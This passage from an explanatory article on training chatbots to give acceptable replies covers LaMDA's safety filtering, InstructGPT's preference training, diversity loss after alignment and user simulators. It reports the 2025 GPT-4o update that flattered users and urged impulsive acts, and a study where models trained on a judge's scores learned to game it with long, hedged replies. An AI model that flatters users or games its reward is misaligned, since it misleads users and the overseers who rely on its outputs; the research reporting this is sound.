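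Three of the researchers independently labelled 75 replies and mostly agreed on which ones affirmed the offensive statement. However, all three thought that whether a reply affirmed the statement was a poor guide to whether it was appropriate. "I'm not sure what you mean by that" doesn't endorse an insult, but it may be too weak an answer to open hatred.

### Replies that are true only of people

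Some replies are acceptable from a person but not from a machine, because they can't be true of a machine. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked crowdworkers about 880 short exchanges from nine sources. Some crowdworkers imagined the second speaker as a friendly humanoid robot of the future, and others as a chatbot from 2027. They rated whether the machine could truthfully give the reply and whether they would be comfortable with it.

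| Source of the replies | Rated impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| BlenderBot's own replies | About a third |
| Character descriptions used to train chatbots | About half |

This problem is mostly separate from offensiveness. Profanity correlated only weakly with the ratings (−0.18), and a line like "that movie made me cry" would pass any filter for abuse. Meena's claim to be studying marine biology in Hawaii is similar, and better prediction would not remove such claims.

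The ratings are noisy. About four people rated each question, and more than a third of the low ratings that Gros and colleagues examined came with explanations too unclear to classify. But the differences between sources are large, and one would expect them, since a machine can book a table without having a body or having had a childhood.

### Surprise and plausibility

If a model's probabilities matched people's sense of what could come next, low probabilities would at least identify replies that don't fit the conversation. Wallbridge, Bell and Lai (2023) tested this in *Do dialogue representations align with perception?*, using ten excerpts from Switchboard telephone calls. Each excerpt came with its real next turn and nine turns from elsewhere in the collection. People had rated how likely each of the ten turns was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

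Wallbridge and colleagues compared these ratings with two models trained on Switchboard. One was TurnGPT, a version of GPT-2 adapted to conversation by marking who is speaking. Its surprise correlated weakly to moderately with the ratings, between −0.30 and −0.46 depending on how they combined the surprise of individual tokens. The other, BERT-FP, was trained to tell the real next turn from wrong ones, and its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.64.

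Part of the reason may be that the two kinds of training lead to different scores. Suppose a selection model sees each context *c* once with its real next turn and once with a turn drawn at random from the whole collection. An ideal model then gives a turn *u* this probability of being the real one:

$$P(\text{real} \mid c, u) = \frac{p(u \mid c)}{p(u \mid c) + p(u)}$$

The formula compares how likely a turn is in this context with how likely it is in general, as Li and colleagues' score against dull replies did. In the earlier example, "I don't know" had a probability of 0.04 after the message and 0.03 in general, so the ideal selection model gives it a 0.57 probability of belonging in this conversation. Each specific reply had a probability of 0.001 after the message and 0.00001 in general, so it gets 0.99. A specific reply therefore scores much higher than "I don't know", even though it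 is a much less likely reply to the message.

People seem to fall between BERT-FP and TurnGPT. BERT-FP gave its highest score to the real turn in nine of the ten conversations, and people's average ratings were highest for it in seven. TurnGPT's surprise picked it out in only three or four. In two of the three conversations where people missed the real turn, they preferred a generic reply such as "mhm" or "yeah", which they were right to find plausible. They also gave fairly good ratings to questions that changed the subject, while BERT-FP scored these low.

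The results are evidence that word-by-word surprise is a poor measure of how plausible people find a reply. They don't show that next-token training is the cause, because the two models also differed in design and in their training before Switchboard. BERT-FP also had an advantage because its training task was almost the same as the test, in which most turns came from other conversations.

The study also did not measure social acceptability, because the raters judged only how likely a turn was. An insult during a quarrel can be very likely, so a model that matched these ratings perfectly would give it a high score.

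### Do chatbots need a stake in social norms?

In the *Noema* essay *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that prediction leaves out the main reason people avoid saying the wrong thing. They say most everyday conversations follow loose scripts, such as those for ordering food or apologizing for being late. Social norms govern the scripts, and people punish those who break them by gossiping about or avoiding them. Speakers therefore have a reputation to protect, and most have also learned to feel shame or disgust at the right moments.

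A chatbot that predicts conversation usually follows these norms, because most people in its training data do. But racist tirades and conspiracy theories are also common online, and a slightly different prompt can make them the likely continuation. Browning and LeCun argue that nothing then stops the chatbot from producing them, since it has no reputation to lose and wants nothing from the conversation. They conclude that chatbots will never converse as people do just by saying statistically likely things.

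The invented forum supports this conclusion about prediction, but it doesn't show that a chatbot needs a stake of its own to behave acceptably. A calculator gives correct answers without any interest in being right. People with a stake also misbehave, like the Reddit users who agreed with 42% of offensive comments. Browning and LeCun could answer that anonymous users have little reputation at risk, so one would expect them to behave this way.

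A chatbot's developer also has a reputation to protect. Browning and LeCun acknowledge that companies spend a lot of time repairing their chatbots, but expect the repairs to fall short because a chatbot can say the wrong thing in too many ways to predict. This objection is stronger than the one about chatbots' lack of shame, because evidence could show whether repairs made for some conversations carry over to others.

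Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask which norms a chatbot should follow. They begin with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative. According to his maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant and be clear. A chatbot can't apply these maxims without knowing what the conversation is for. Accuracy matters a great deal in a discussion between scientists, but a storyteller is free to make things up. Civility is an important norm in public political debate, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see Tay's tweets as a failure of civility.

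The speaker's purpose also matters. "It's raining" reports a fact, so you can check whether it is true. But a promise to help if your bicycle breaks down is worthless from a chatbot that can't come and may not remember promising. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are also wary of chatbots that express feelings, for much the same reason that raters thought a machine couldn't truthfully claim to have cried. They allow exceptions, such as a therapy chatbot that says it is sorry to hear something, if this helps the patient and the patient knows they are talking to a chatbot.

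On their account, the task looks harder because no single standard of a good reply covers every conversation. Removing bad replies also looks insufficient, since a chatbot that never offends may still be useless to a scientist or a novelist.

### Learning norms from ratings

One answer to Browning and LeCun is that a chatbot could learn norms from examples without having a stake in them. People can often recognize an unacceptable reply even if they can't state the rule it breaks. If enough people rate replies, a model can learn to predict the ratings, and the software can discard replies that people would probably reject. Browning and LeCun note that ChatGPT's developers used human ratings in a similar way, but call this a slight modification of prediction.

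Google's LaMDA was an early large test of the idea. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained base models of three sizes on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages. The largest had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The researchers then collected two main sets of ratings.

To collect ratings of quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about anything they liked. Five other crowdworkers rated each of its replies as sensible, specific or interesting, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. To collect ratings of safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations. In each, they either chatted naturally, raised sensitive subjects or tried to provoke a harmful reply. Three raters then checked each reply against a list of safety objectives that Google based on its AI principles.

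LaMDA learned to predict these ratings the same way it had learned conversation, by predicting the next token. Each training example contained a message, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and then the rating. The same model could therefore write a reply and estimate how raters would score it.

To answer a user, the software generated several candidate replies and removed any whose predicted safety was too low. It ranked the rest by this score:

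$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose someone complains that everyone from the next town is stupid, and the program requires a predicted safety of at least 0.8. With invented numbers, three candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | Probability as a reply | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know, right?" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Removed |
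| "OK." | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.47 |
| "Did something happen with one of them?" | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.95 |

The chatbot gives the last of the three replies, although it is the least likely. If the program had ranked the replies by quality alone, "I know, right?" would have scored 3.00 and beaten "OK." The safety prediction depends on the earlier message, so "I know, right?" could pass after a complaint about the weather.

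Thoppilan and colleagues also used these predictions to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training data, and trained LaMDA further on them. This made good candidates more likely in the first place.

Without training on the ratings, larger models gave better replies but were hardly any safer. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because next-token training follows the distribution of the training text, which includes both safe and unsafe examples. The invented forum has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Training on the ratings improved safety at every model size. The final version's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time, and Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a base model might have to be orders of magnitude larger to match that.

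LaMDA's factual claims needed a different remedy, because raters can't always tell that a plausible statement is false. In one conversation, the base model claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was almost over when she held her first solo exhibitions. Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers look up such claims and correct the replies, then trained LaMDA to do the same with a search system, a calculator and a translator. After searching for Gascoigne, the trained model dropped the claim about Miró and mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. Known sources supported 73.2% of the final model's replies that made claims about the world.

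These results count against the idea that a chatbot must care about norms before it can follow them more closely, but they don't refute Browning and LeCun's prediction that repairs will always lag behind. LaMDA still scored far below crowdworkers on safety when tested with provocative messages, even though those messages were collected in the same effort as its training examples. People trying to break a chatbot in public would try things the crowdworkers hadn't thought of.

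LaMDA also learned one company's safety objectives from how crowdworkers applied them to English conversations. A reply met an objective if at least two of the three raters saw no violation, so it could count as safe even if one objected.

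## Training the model to be one acceptable speaker

LaMDA's software filtered out the worst replies of a model that could speak as almost anyone. From 2021 on, developers increasingly trained models to speak as a helpful AI assistant, by making the replies such an assistant would give more probable. Raters liked the results much better, but the replies became less varied, and training on approval eventually produced a chatbot that flattered people.

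### An assistant described in a prompt

The simplest way to make a model speak as one character is to describe that character in the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. The conversations were between people and an AI assistant that was helpful, polite and open about what it didn't know. The user's message then looks like the start of a fifteenth conversation, so a base model is likely to continue with an answer in the same assistant's manner.

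In the mixture formula for replies, the prompt changes *p(z|c)*, the probability of each speaker state given the context, but not the model itself. Many kinds of speaker could reply after an insult on a forum, but few could after 14 conversations with the same patient assistant.

Such a long prompt takes up room in the context, so Askell and colleagues also trained the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it gave with it. They found that larger models benefited more from interventions of this kind. But a prompt can only select a speaker that the base model can already imitate, and 14 examples can't show how the assistant should behave in every situation.

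### InstructGPT

GPT-3 often failed to act as an assistant. In one example OpenAI published, someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it continued with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable way to continue a document, because a page with one such request may well contain a list of them.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict those answers. This is instruction tuning, which uses the ordinary next-token objective on carefully chosen text. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each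 output a score *r* that predicts these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If output *A* scores one point more than *B*, the formula predicts that raters will prefer *A* 73% of the time. In the last step, InstructGPT answered more prompts, and training adjusted it to write answers that the reward model scored higher.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Adding examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt narrowed the gap, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

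Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who had, so InstructGPT had learned more than the tastes of its own trainers. But two contractors agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time. Most of the prompts were requests for a piece of text, an answer or some ideas, and only about 8% were chat. The result is therefore strong evidence that people prefer this kind of assistant for tasks, but weaker evidence that they prefer it for conversation.

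### What preference training rewards

Preference training gives the model two competing aims, a high reward and a small departure from the model it started as. If *p* is the original model's distribution over replies and π is the new one, training looks for the π that maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}[r(u)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average reward of the new model's replies. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original, weighted by β. The penalty keeps the new model from producing strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. For simplicity, *p* here is the base model, although developers usually start from an instruction-tuned model.

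The best possible π has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(u) = \frac{p(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u} p(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}$$

The optimal distribution π\* multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective equals β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

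Suppose a base model gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters prefer the first, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With β = 0.5, the first reply's probability grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.39, before rescaling.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Before rescaling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.88 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
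| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.64, equivalent to going from 2.8 equally likely replies to 1.6. The base model would score 0.50 on the objective. Always giving the first reply scores 0.65, because the penalty cancels part of the reward, and the mixture in the table scores 0.72. A smaller β gives the reward more weight. With β = 0.1, the first reply's probability would exceed 0.9999.

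By the same formula, this training can make common but unacceptable replies rarer. In the invented forum, 60% of replies endorsed an insult. If objecting earns a reward of 1 and endorsing earns 0, the share of endorsements falls to 17% with β = 0.5 and to 1% with β = 0.2. The forum's original rate still affects the result, but raters can now outweigh it.

The penalty does little to protect variety because it measures the divergence by averaging over the new model's replies, so a reply that the new model has dropped adds nothing to it. If the model always gives the first reply in the example, the penalty is just 1 bit. Next-token training measures the divergence in the other direction, averaging over what people say, so its penalty would be infinite for a model that gave a real human reply zero probability.

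Even so, the objective doesn't necessarily make the model repetitive. If all three replies had the same reward, their probabilities would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the third had a reward of 1 and β was 1, entropy would rise slightly, to 1.54 bits. How much variety the model loses therefore depends on what the raters reward, on β and on the instruction tuning that came first.

### How much the choices narrow

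In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the loss with the branching factor, the number of plausible next steps. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up over every text the model might write, so they estimated it from 50 outputs per prompt, drawn by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy at every token. For long ones, they used the average surprise of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and gets close to the average entropy as the text gets longer.

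"How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon" compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their assistant versions. It measured each model's branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. The assistants' branching factor was generally lower by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of some outputs it was 1.2, compared with 12 for the base model. A model has a branching factor of about 1.2 if it gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%. Assistant training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, whether it was Llama 2 or Llama 3, or the amount of detail in the prompt.

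The absolute numbers are probably too low because 50 samples miss many rare continuations, but the ratios between a base model and its assistant version are more reliable. The average also does not show where the choices occur. For example, the branching factor over two tokens is 2 whether the first token has two bits of entropy and the second has none, or each has one bit.

In the main tasks, the models answered exam questions, wrote stories and news, wrote text under constraints such as banned words, and continued strings of random characters. The random strings had the largest average ratio, about 10. None of these tasks was casual conversation, so replies to "How was your weekend?" may not narrow by the same factor.

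The choice of decoding method matters less when a model's distribution is narrow. Yang and colleagues gave models exam questions in science and mathematics, first with cautious sampling (temperature 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9), then with plain sampling. The base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% correct to 63.5%, while its assistant version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A smaller assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell more than the larger one, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

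In both kinds of model, the branching factor also tended to fall as the output got longer. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then began to fall again. In a test somewhat closer to conversation, a model carrying out a plan received a message about how things were going. The model had more options for its next step after a message that upset the plan than after a message that all was well, but the difference was smaller in models with heavier assistant training. People's turns in a conversation are often unexpected too, so they might keep an assistant's replies from narrowing as much as a long text does.

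### Where the narrowing comes from

Yang and colleagues suspected that a base model can already produce the assistant's predictable text, and that training mostly teaches it to begin with words like "Sure" that lead to such text. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B answer users' instructions. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a much smaller assistant model supplied one word. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped.

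Some of this drop follows from the procedure, which takes over the choice where the base model is most uncertain. The fact that the base model seldom needed help later on is better evidence. It fits Askell and colleagues' experience with prompts, since in both cases a change to the context made a base model behave more like an assistant. It doesn't show that the two kinds of model are the same internally, or that a few opening words would keep a base model polite when someone provokes it.

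Other researchers disagree about which training step narrows the output most. Yang and colleagues measured story writing after each step, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions. The preference training in the table is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Models | Fall in branching factor from instruction tuning | Fall from preference training |
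|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion parameters | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | 42.0% | 7.7% |

By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports research in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After the full training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that instruction-style training on examples can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

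The measurements may conflict partly because they measure different things. If instruction tuning teaches a model to begin every answer in the same format, its branching factor falls, but the answers can still differ in content. Preference training could then reduce some of that variation in content. Nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement, and the training data also differed.

### Similar answers from different models

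If every developer trains its model to be the same sort of assistant, different models may give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. The paper measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

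When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. Most models called time a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests make a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They found a typical similarity of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all pairs from the same model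 did so, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than answers expressing different ideas would be, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed a claim that the time metaphors formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used the river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. In their own test of 15 models, including several released in 2026, 80.5% of answers used the river. Answers from a single model were about as similar to one another as in the original study, so newer models still seem to have the problem.

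Neither study compared the models with people, so we don't know from them whether people would do better. People might also compare time to a river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. Jiang and colleagues did not establish that preference training made the models resemble one another. They suggest that shared training data could also contribute, or that some models may have learned from others' output.

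Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers varied more in meaning by the researchers' measures. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and they didn't check whether the answers were good.

### A taste for the familiar

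Raters may reduce variety even when they think they are judging only quality. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

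The preference objective shows why this matters. Suppose raters add a bonus of α ln *p(u)* to a reply's true quality, where *p(u)* is its probability under the base model. A reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will include the bonus, and the best distribution becomes:

$$\pi^*(u) \propto p(u)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(u)/\beta}$$

The exponent has the same effect as sampling at a temperature below 1. If α equals β and the three replies in the earlier example are equally good, their probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits. Without the bonus, the probabilities wouldn't change. Because the exponent depends on α/β, even a weak preference for familiar text has a large effect when β is small. More ratings can't remove the bias, since the reward model would only learn it more accurately.

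Reward models also make mistakes of their own. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will push the assistant towards that answer even though it is no better.

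Using language models as raters doesn't obviously help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that these models prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that assistant training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking the assistant for several answers, each with its probability. A request for one joke about coffee tends to get the most typical joke, while a list of five has to contain others. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. But the probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) got similar or better results by asking only for as many answers as possible. On simple questions with many correct answers, 50 answers from GPT-4o scored 89.8%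 for coverage with this plain request and 68.6% with the original version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes another approach, which switches between a base model and its assistant version from one token to the next. The aim is to combine the base model's variety with the assistant's quality.

### Why an assistant might be right to vary less

Much of a base model's variety comes from switching between speakers, which is undesirable in an assistant. Vinyals and Le's chatbot, for example, said it was a lawyer and then a doctor. An assistant that gave different advice about a drug each time it was asked would be dangerous, even if somebody on the internet would give each of those answers. Yang and colleagues point out that a low branching factor may be desirable for questions with one correct answer.

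Fixing the speaker should reduce entropy even if that speaker talks as freely as a person does. In the weekend example, knowing the speaker's state reduced the possible replies from eight to two. A person who was ill all weekend isn't repetitive for not mentioning a trip to the coast. A lower branching factor is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault.

An assistant can also vary less from one answer to the next but include more variety within each answer. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Lake and colleagues that assistants combine information from many possible base-model answers into longer, more standard ones. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Someone looking for ideas may find this more useful than a single answer, though it would be an odd way to reply to a friend.

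The argument for consistency is strongest for facts, safety and what the assistant says about itself. It is much weaker for metaphors and jokes, where a consistent speaker could still say something new each time. It also doesn't account for how many people an assistant talks to. An assistant with one favourite metaphor repeats it to millions of people, while a human adviser would repeat it to only a few clients.

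### When people reward flattery

Approval can also be a poor guide to what is acceptable. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

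One cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changing the rewards' weights can sharply alter behaviour. Suppose a candid reply and a flattering one start out equally likely. The main reward gives 1 point to the candid reply, the new reward gives 1 point to the flattering one, and β is 0.1.

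| Weight of the main reward | Weight of the thumbs reward | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 88% |

OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users liked the new version in trials that compared it with the old one, and OpenAI released it.

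The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the users being flattered. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests, so they had less reason to enjoy being agreed with. Users also rate a reply soon after reading it, usually before they can know the results of following it. A thumbs-up for a reply that encourages someone to quit their job therefore doesn't measure how quitting turned out.

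Paid raters can reward agreement too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. The GPT-4o update therefore seems to have amplified a tendency that ordinary preference training already had.

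After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Letting people choose a personality could reduce this problem, but some would presumably choose one that flatters them.

Later measurements suggest the problem wasn't limited to one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in about half of the cases where the forum had decided against the poster.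 Strangers on a forum may be harsher than friends, so the size of the gap depends on whom the models are compared with.

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After talking to a flattering version, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

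## Predicting and imitating what people say

Assistant training gives developers a model of a good reply, but not of the people who talk to the assistant. Testing an assistant with real users is slow, so many tests use a user simulator, a model that produces the human side of a conversation. Researchers have usually made one by asking an assistant model to play a user. In 2025 and 2026, several groups returned to predicting what people say, by training models on human turns or by using base models directly.

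### Training on the user's turns

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained user simulators on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. These models learned to predict the user's turns instead of the assistant's. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one in which the model learns to output a special token that ends the conversation. After removing near-duplicates, such as a template that recurred in 81,196 conversations, the researchers had about 344,000 conversations for training.

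A user simulator is more useful if a tester can choose the simulated user's goal. Naous and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read each conversation and summarize the user's goal without the details. For example, the simulator learned to produce the message "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria" from the goal of getting recommendations of places to see in Algeria. If the goal had been more detailed, the simulator could have copied the message from it.

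They tested the models on WildChat users who were not in the training data, and on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations between people and assistants. The table shows the models' perplexity on what the users wrote, with and without the goal. UserLM-8b, the larger of the two simulators they trained, has 8 billion parameters.

| Model | WildChat | WildChat, with goal | PRISM | PRISM, with goal |
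|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 48.13 | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 26.19 | 21.40 | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 4.33 | 14.92 | 7.42 |

UserLM-8b predicted users far better than the other models. Giving it the user's goal halved its perplexity on PRISM, a reduction of about 1 bit per token. This is roughly how much uncertainty came from not knowing what the person wanted, which is one part of the speaker state. The estimate is probably too high, because GPT-4o wrote each goal after reading the turns that UserLM-8b then had to predict.

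Assistant models also had trouble staying in the role of a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered the question itself about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time and UserLM-8b 95%. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation, although its instructions allowed it to.

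GPT-4o-mini played the user better than GPT-4o in both tests, although it is a smaller and less capable assistant. A person who wants something usually has to be more stubborn than an assistant. Naous and colleagues think that assistants accept distractions because their training makes them agreeable.

### GPT-4o with a less cooperative user

To test whether the choice of simulator matters in practice, Naous and colleagues had simulated users attempt 65 tasks with GPT-4o's help. Each task was a maths word problem or a short Python program, and each simulator attempted every task ten times. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

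Naous and colleagues conclude that assistants struggle with realistic users, though most of the fall in performance came from the maths problems, which were only about a third of the tasks.

| Tasks | User | Needed information revealed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-4o | 97.1% | 85% |
| Maths | UserLM-8b | 76.5% | 46% |
| Code | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 70% |
| Code | UserLM-8b | 76.6% | 63% |

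The assistant needed every piece of information in the maths problems to solve them reliably, and UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of it. In the programming tasks, where the two simulators revealed similar amounts of information, the assistant's success fell by only 7 points. Some of that fall may have come from new requirements that UserLM-8b added in almost half of its programming conversations, such as a particular function name or a ban on Python's built-in commands for finding a minimum or maximum.

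Real users also leave things out and change their minds, so some of this difficulty is realistic. But Naous and colleagues did not have people attempt the same tasks, so it is unclear whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the result with real users. A person who wanted the answer to a maths problem would probably supply a missing number once the assistant's mistake made the gap obvious.

The simulator also needed help to produce usable conversations. The software stopped it from ending the conversation and from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", because it used those openings too often. It also rejected messages that repeated an earlier one or were longer than 25 words, since longer messages tended to give away the whole problem at once. Naous and colleagues expect larger simulators to need fewer of these rules.

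The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's score can depend heavily on who plays the user. It is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o serves real people, and it does not show how newer assistants would perform.

### Rewarding resemblance to the real reply

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares ways of training a model to predict the next turn in a conversation between two people. The experiments used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that many earlier chatbots learned from, and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model with 3 billion parameters.

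One method was fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-token training on the human replies. In another, the model wrote 16 candidate replies to each conversation, and a second copy of Qwen scored each candidate on how closely it matched the real reply in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it included. Training then made high-scoring replies more likely. In some versions, the model wrote out its reasoning before the reply.

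The table gives the average log-probability of the real replies. The perplexities are calculated on the assumption that these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens. The last column shows how often annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one.

| Training | Log-probability | Perplexity | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 35 | 36.50% |
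| Fine-tuning on human replies | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 81 | Never |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 27,000 | Never |
| Human replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the models got worse at predicting people. Their replies became long and overly polite, repeated what the other speaker had just said, or offered several alternative lines in parentheses. A reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include whatever the real speaker said, so it can score well for completeness even though people don't talk that way. When Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks, new ones appeared.

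A better judge would probably help, since the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. But even a perfect judge would not make the model match the variety of human replies. Take the earlier example in which people say "Fine, thanks" half the time and otherwise give one of four specific replies, each with a probability of ⅛. Suppose the judge awards 1 point when the model's reply is the same as the real one and 0 otherwise. A model that replies exactly as people do matches the real reply 31% of the time:

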